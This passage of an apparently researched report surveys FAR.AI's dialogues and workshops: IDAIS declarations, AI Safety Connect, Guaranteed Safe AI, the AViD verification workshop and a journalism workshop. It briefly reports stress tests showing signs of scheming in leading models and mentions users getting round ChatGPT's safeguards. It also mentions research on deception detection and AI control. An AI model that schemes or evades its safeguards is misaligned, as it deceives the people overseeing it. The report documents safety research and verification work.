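Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes the London dialogue, a three-day meeting on a more immediate danger, attacks that AI makes easier. The declaration's full text appears in Chinese and English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026). The signatories predicted that within a year, people with very few resources would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states. They expected biological misuse to follow more slowly.

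Their proposals were much more specific than those from Oxford. Governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber capability at which a model must be tested and its release may be delayed, and they would write these into a legal compact instead of relying on voluntary promises. Trusted defenders would get early access to the most capable models so they could fix weaknesses before attackers found them. For open-weight models, which can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, the signatories recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, though they admitted that this would slow its spread but not stop it for good. They also wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA.

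Readers will be able to check the prediction about cyberattacks in April 2027. The earlier statements were mostly about what future systems might do and contained few such predictions.

### AI Safety Connect

FAR.AI continued some international work after SAIF left. In September 2025 it worked with the think tank The Future Society and Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded, to organise a meeting of AI Safety Connect during the UN General Assembly in New York. FAR.AI reports in *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025) that more than 100 leaders from governments, AI companies, civil society and universities attended.

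Nicolas Miailhe and Cyrus Hodes, who also co-founded The Future Society, started AI Safety Connect with a meeting in Paris in February 2025, according to Communications of the ACM's *AI Safety Connect Addresses a Key Concern at the U.N. General Assembly*. It is not FAR.AI's own series, and it is much more public and official than IDAIS. Finland's foreign minister and Singapore's digital minister spoke at its New York event, where three of the panels dealt with red lines, company practice and safety institutes.

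Gleave moderated the panel on companies. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explained how the forum works with its members to identify unacceptable risks, especially in biology and cybersecurity. A senior executive of the Chinese cloud company UCloud spoke of safety in a quite different sense, saying that her customers worried most about leaks of private data. Gleave concluded that developers around the world need shared technical standards against misuse, and he later made the same argument at the London and Seoul Alignment Workshops.

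In September 2026, AI Safety Connect, CeSIA and The Future Society issued the *Statement on RSI 2026*, urging governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. FAR.AI was not one of the issuing organisations.

### The case for such dialogues, and the risks

On the day of the Oxford statement, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) published *International AI safety dialogues*, a report with advice for people who organise such meetings. Heide was then at the Centre for the Governance of AI, but he was also the press contact for the Oxford dialogue, with a FAR.AI email address, and he went on to run SAIF. The report is useful as an account of the thinking behind IDAIS, but it is not a neutral assessment.

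Its main argument for publishing a statement is that American and Chinese developers may both neglect safety measures because each expects the other to. If experts from both countries publicly name the same dangers, each side has some reason to think that the other takes them seriously. It also expresses the hope that dialogues will spread knowledge of the risks and prepare the way for formal agreements. It predicts that much of the influence will come from participants talking privately to their own institutions, which would leave few public traces.

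The authors discuss three ways in which a dialogue could do harm:

- Participants may come away more impressed by the power of advanced AI than by its dangers, and push their own side to build it faster.
- People at home may accuse participants of helping an adversary or conducting foreign policy without permission, which would weaken the influence of the people most concerned about safety.
- Researchers may reveal how to build more capable systems while they discuss how to make them safe.

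The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Topics for track IIs* also lists the spread of such knowledge among the harms most likely to concern policymakers. Organisers can reduce this risk by keeping technical details off the agenda, but an overly general discussion will not help anyone design a safety test.

Guest and colleagues drew much of their advice from the Pugwash Conferences, which brought scientists from both sides of the Cold War together from 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons. Pugwash lost credibility in the United States partly because it took a lot of money from Cyrus Eaton, whom many Americans considered sympathetic to communism. Guest and colleagues therefore recommended non-partisan funding. SAIF takes no money from corporate AI labs, but at least one of its partners is involved in the AI competition. Guest and colleagues describe the Beijing Academy of AI as a quasi-government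 organisation and a leading developer of advanced models.

They also recommended neutral venues, such as Singapore or Switzerland, and participants from third countries. IDAIS has met twice in China and three times in Britain or Italy, both American allies. Inviting more countries does not easily restore the balance, because nearly all the other leaders in AI research are also American allies. As for continuity, ten of the 19 people who signed in Oxford also signed in Beijing and Venice. Repeated meetings can build trust, but they also mean that each new statement partly reflects agreement among the same people.

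Another difficulty is that the English and Chinese versions of the statements sometimes differ. The English version of the Oxford statement says that AI "may" pose an existential risk in the coming decades, while the Chinese version says that it will. The London statement refers in English to trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake, but in Chinese to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. These differences do not change the recommendations, but they are awkward in documents meant to show agreement.

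### Evidence of influence

Zhang made the strongest claim for the dialogues in FAR.AI's report on Venice. He said many governments, including China's, had used the statements as "a critical and credible source of references" for policies and regulations. He didn't name any of the policies. Zhang is well connected, but he is also one of the four conveners.

*The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies, makes a similar claim, stating that the Oxford and Beijing texts "have informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". Its footnote cites *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), by Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues. Siddiqui works for SAIF and signed the Venice statement. The paper describes the dialogues as complementing official efforts, and its review of US–China diplomacy does not identify a negotiation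 in which officials used either text. ITU's claim therefore adds little independent support to Zhang's.

Researchers have used the statements. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes the first two as evidence of shared concern, and AGORA, an archive of AI governance documents, includes the Oxford text under IDAIS (2023). These uses are evidence that people read the statements, but not that the statements have affected policy.

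Zhipu offers a more promising sign of the dialogues' influence. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, notes that its chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024. Two months later, Zhipu became the first Chinese company to join the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which developers promised at a summit in Seoul to implement safeguards. The dialogue may have helped bring this about, but the chief executive may have signed both because he was already concerned, or because Zhipu wanted international recognition. Sheehan does not say that signing the statement led Zhipu to join the commitments.

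Sheehan also writes that academics in China often sit on government advisory bodies and have more say in policy than their American counterparts, so persuading a few senior scientists could greatly affect policy. But several of these scientists were worried about AI safety before IDAIS existed. Yao had raised the subject in public talks since about 2020, and a Chinese government committee called for AI to remain "always under human control" in 2021. The dialogues can hardly be the origin of these views, though they may have made them more prominent.

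Three IDAIS participants later helped to create the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the association to a group of internationally connected experts, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, the policy scholar Xue Lan and Yao, who all signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing and Venice. It argues that taking part in international forums helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy concern in China, and cites the Bletchley summit and a 2023 statement on extinction risk as examples. IDAIS may have contributed too, but its effect can't be separated from theirs.

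The association mainly represents China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test advanced models itself. Singer and colleagues suspect that the government supports it largely to gain a place in international discussions. They proposed the World AI Conference of July 2025 as an early test of the association's influence within China. The results were mixed. The newsletter recap *Special Edition* reports that the association hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety and that China released a global action plan with detailed safety proposals, but that it was unclear how the plan would be carried out.

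Some observers doubt that the two sides agree as much as joint statements suggest. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and Sheehan points out that officials can use it for anything from loss of control over AI to politically sensitive content. The IDAIS texts largely avoid this ambiguity by listing specific dangers, but an official who welcomes a statement on *anquan* may be thinking of something other than those dangers.

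Nearly all of this evidence concerns China. The published accounts describe presentations to Chinese officials in Beijing and Shanghai but no comparable session with American officials, although the London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility for coordinating the response.

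## Workshops on single subjects and the weekly seminar

FAR.AI also runs events on single problems. Their purpose, according to its page *Specialized Workshops*, is "concrete research progress and coordination among experts", though this doesn't fit every event FAR.AI puts under that label, such as TIAP and a workshop for reporters. FAR.AI holds many of these events with a partner or close to the date of a larger conference, which largely determines who attends.

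### Guaranteed Safe AI, April 2024

On 19 April 2024, FAR.AI held a workshop in Berkeley for AI scientists who, according to its page *Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop*, had "independently converged" on similar ideas. They wanted AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proven upper limit on the chance of a particular harm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper with 17 authors, followed in May.

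The collaboration began before the workshop. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark of MIT noticed how similar their research plans were. In the paper's acknowledgements, they call this "a key causal factor" in its creation. Ben Goldhaber, who ran FAR.Labs from mid-2023 to early 2025 according to FAR.AI's biography *Ben Goldhaber*, coordinated the project with co-author Nora Ammann. He said in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI?*, that the scientists had reached their ideas "almost independently or to some extent independently", and mentioned a series of workshops for writing the paper. The Berkeley meeting was probably one of these. The paper came out only weeks after that meeting, so much of the text may already have existed.

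Dalrymple and colleagues compared AI with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI needs a similar change because tests can miss the inputs that cause harm. Testers spent months on ChatGPT, for example, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

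The proposed guarantee has three parts. A "world model" describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A "safety specification" defines which effects are acceptable. A "verifier" then checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces a proof or a numerical risk limit that others can check. For an AI system that designs DNA sequences, the world model would cover how molecular structures relate to disease, and the specification would rule out sequences useful for making pathogens. The verifier would approve a sequence only if the risk stayed below a set threshold.

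Such a guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proven safe over *n* steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^*n*. After 1,000 steps, this lower limit is about 37% for an error rate of one in a thousand and 99.9% for one in a million.

Writing the specification is also difficult. A chatbot that must never give harmful advice needs a formal definition of harm, and people disagree about what counts. If developers use something easier to measure instead, a capable system may satisfy that measure and still do harm.

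In the paper, Dalrymple and colleagues also answered the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least makes them explicit. They added that if an AI system can reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The second argument is weaker, because the system could plan with an internal model that nobody can read, while the proposal works best with one that people can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues doubted that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and readable. They suggested checking a system against a whole set of possible human behaviours instead, though a very broad set would make it harder for any useful system to pass.

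A monthly series called the Provable AI Safety Seminars adopted the paper's name for this approach, as horizonomega wrote in *Announcing the Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars* (2024).

The plan has changed considerably at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder where Dalrymple led a programme on the same ideas. The programme has £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Its first plan dates from early 2024, so it did not originate from the Berkeley workshop. The programme aimed to show that powerful AI could work behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output, and to build agreement that nobody should deploy it any other way.

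In ARIA's 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple said that the leading models had improved faster than he expected. He thought they would soon have many of the abilities that the programme had meant to develop. Ammann, who now directs the programme, wrote in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that ARIA had moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools. Ammann also thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely than before. The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, one of the fields where Dalrymple expected quicker results.

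### AViD, May 2026

FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, held the Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD) in San Francisco on 17 May 2026. According to FAR.AI's recap, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), over 100 researchers and engineers attended. They discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without full access to it.

An auditor may want to check that a company is still running the model that passed a safety test. The auditor could inspect the model's weights and the servers, but the company has good reason to refuse, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. The company needs a way to prove that it is running the tested model while keeping everything else secret. Cryptographers and hardware security researchers have long worked on problems like this, but many of them have little contact with AI safety. In an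 early announcement, *Verification Workshop*, FAR.AI wrote that much of the relevant work had developed in "separate research communities", with few opportunities to combine it.

FAR.AI therefore held AViD next to the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, one of the main academic conferences on computer security. A date beside NeurIPS would have been more convenient for machine-learning researchers, but the Alignment Workshops already reach them. The speakers listed on the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)*, included the cryptographer Ari Juels of Cornell Tech and Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, who works on detecting hardware tampering. They were invited, however, and FAR.AI does not say how many attendees had come for the security conference.

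Much of the discussion was about proving which version of a model is running, a problem that Ben Bucknall had raised at TIAP less than two months earlier. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes several ways to prove this.

With confidential computing, a chip runs the model in a sealed, encrypted environment and signs a statement of what it has loaded. Some chips can already do this, but the auditor has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of the secret keys. The method also gives limited protection against an attacker with physical access to the chip and is not yet practical for running the largest models at scale.

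Zero-knowledge proofs don't require trusting the chip. They prove mathematically that a computation took place as claimed, without revealing the secret data used in it. A company could use one to prove that a particular model produced an answer while keeping the weights private. Producing the proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than producing the answer. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois told the workshop that researchers had been closing this gap over the previous two years, and FAR.AI thinks real-time proofs for the most advanced models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

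An auditor could also run the same queries again and compare the answers, but the same model can give different answers to the same question. Computers round off numbers, so a chip that adds them in a different order may get a slightly different total, and a small difference can change the next word. If the auditor tolerates such differences, a dishonest company may be able to hide a change within that margin. Roy Rinberg of Harvard presented a prototype meant to solve this problem. The check also requires a complete record of the model's inputs and outputs, because an auditor cannot repeat a query that the company left out.

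Sensors outside the chips provide much rougher evidence. By measuring power use, they may show what general kind of work a data centre is doing while revealing few secrets. This could suit rival governments that have agreed to limit AI development. A state that controls a data centre has plenty of time to tamper with the chips inside, but FAR.AI expects it to have more trouble faking some outside measurements. Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed another check, in which the operator proves that it has erased a chip's memory. This would require no new hardware and would make it harder to keep a hidden model running on the chip.

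These methods could show that a company ran the model it had submitted for testing, or that it used no more computing power than it declared. None of them would prove that a model is safe, which was the Berkeley group's ambition, and someone would still have to decide whether the tests were good enough.

AViD also connected researchers with funders. Abbey Chaver of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving spoke at the event, and the organisers offered quick research grants with a deadline of 8 June, three weeks later. FAR.AI did not name the grant recipients in its recap, but it did advertise jobs building verification systems at RAND and two companies.

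The event was closed-door, with the Chatham House Rule for participants and an off-the-record policy for the press. FAR.AI still posted the talks on YouTube, so the technical proposals are public, but the breakout discussions are not.

### The Journalism Workshop, November 2025

Only reporters could register as guests for the Journalism Workshop in Washington on 17 November 2025. FAR.AI partnered with the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which gives journalists funding, training and placements, according to 80,000 Hours' *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*. On the event page, *Journalism Workshop*, FAR.AI said it wanted to give reporters accurate information and help them build "a stronger network of sources". Unlike Berkeley or AViD, the workshop was not meant to advance research.

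The event page lists the workshop as half a day, but FAR.AI's recap, *When AGI Arrives, Will Journalists Be Ready?* (2025), describes a full day, which fits the programme better. The workshop began with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most intellectual work. Helen Toner explained why experts disagree about when it will arrive, which was also the subject of her talk at the first TIAP. The economist Anton Korinek then discussed jobs with his colleague Ioana Marinescu. He argued that earlier technologies had created new work that only people could do, whereas AGI could do the new work too. How much that reduces the role of human labour would also depend on what AGI costs to run.

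Two talks on China and computer chips followed. Scott Singer said China was racing to use AI across its economy but also had the world's strictest compliance requirements for developers. He thought the United States should compete for customers while coordinating carefully with China on the most serious risks. Saif Khan, formerly of the Commerce Department, explained export controls on chips under Presidents Biden and Trump.

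In the afternoon, Adam Gleave gave an introduction to misalignment, and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic presented research on how it arises in training. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI reported signs of scheming in leading models from stress tests, but stressed that the tests did not represent typical use. Rocco Casagrande of Gryphon Scientific worried less about AI inventing new biological weapons in the near term than about it helping unskilled people obtain known pathogens or repeat old weapons programmes.

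Alex Bores then discussed the RAISE Act and the case for state laws. The day ended with Dean Ball, who had advised President Trump on AI, and Ben Buchanan, who had advised President Biden. The speakers therefore disagreed about policy, and some worked for the companies that reporters cover. But FAR.AI and Tarbell chose the subjects, and none of the sessions in the recap was about copyright, surveillance or bias in existing systems. A reporter who relied only on contacts made there would know more people who think about AGI than people who study those problems.

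The default rule was "on background", which generally lets journalists use what they hear without naming the speaker. Speakers could go on the record if they said so before they began. At meals and during breaks, the speaker and the journalist both had to confirm the terms before they talked. Off-the-record rules like AViD's would have made little sense, since reporters could not have published what they learned. FAR.AI has not said how many journalists attended or which articles came out of the workshop.

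### Paris, Cambridge and Berkeley

FAR.AI ran the Paris AI Security Forum with the AI Risk Mitigation Fund on 9 February 2025, the day before the AI Action Summit opened in the same city. According to AI Security Forum's *[Public] Paris Event Invite kit*, the organisers chose the date with the summit in mind and asked recipients to pass on the invitation because the strongest attendees often came through referrals. They planned for 150 people, and around 200 came, FAR.AI reports in *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). The speakers listed on the forum's page, AI Security Forum, included security staff from Meta and Palo Alto Networks and an expert from the European Commission's AI Office.

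FAR.AI partnered with the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative on the Cambridge AI Research Directions Workshop, announced for 28 September 2026 in Massachusetts. The initiative supports student AI safety groups at Harvard and MIT, according to its fundraising page, *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*. The workshop was for academics from doctoral students to professors, including economists and political scientists, and people without an invitation could apply. The event page, *Cambridge AI Research Directions (CAIRD) Workshop*, set the same privacy rules as AViD's. The workshop probably took place, because FAR.AI later moved it to the recent events on its *Events* page, but the description there still says that FAR.AI "will co-host" it and does not report what happened.

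FAR.AI's *Past Events* also includes two editions of ControlConf, a conference on AI control, held in London in March 2025 and Berkeley in April 2026. At one of the much smaller events, about 25 researchers met in San Francisco in February 2026 to discuss how to detect and prevent deception by AI systems, according to *FAR.AI Staff*.

The weekly FAR.AI Seminar is held at FAR.Labs in Berkeley, independently of any conference, and people elsewhere can watch it online. *FAR Seminar* lists 21 sessions from February 2024 to October 2025, too few for a weekly series, so the list is probably incomplete. Most are technical, such as Tom Tseng's talk on defending Go-playing AI against attacks, but Aaron Scher presented a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and Siméon Campos spoke about the EU's Code of Practice. Some speakers may be in town for other events. Bengio, for example, gave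 a seminar on "provably safe" AI on 16 April 2024, three days before the Guaranteed Safe AI Workshop, also in Berkeley.
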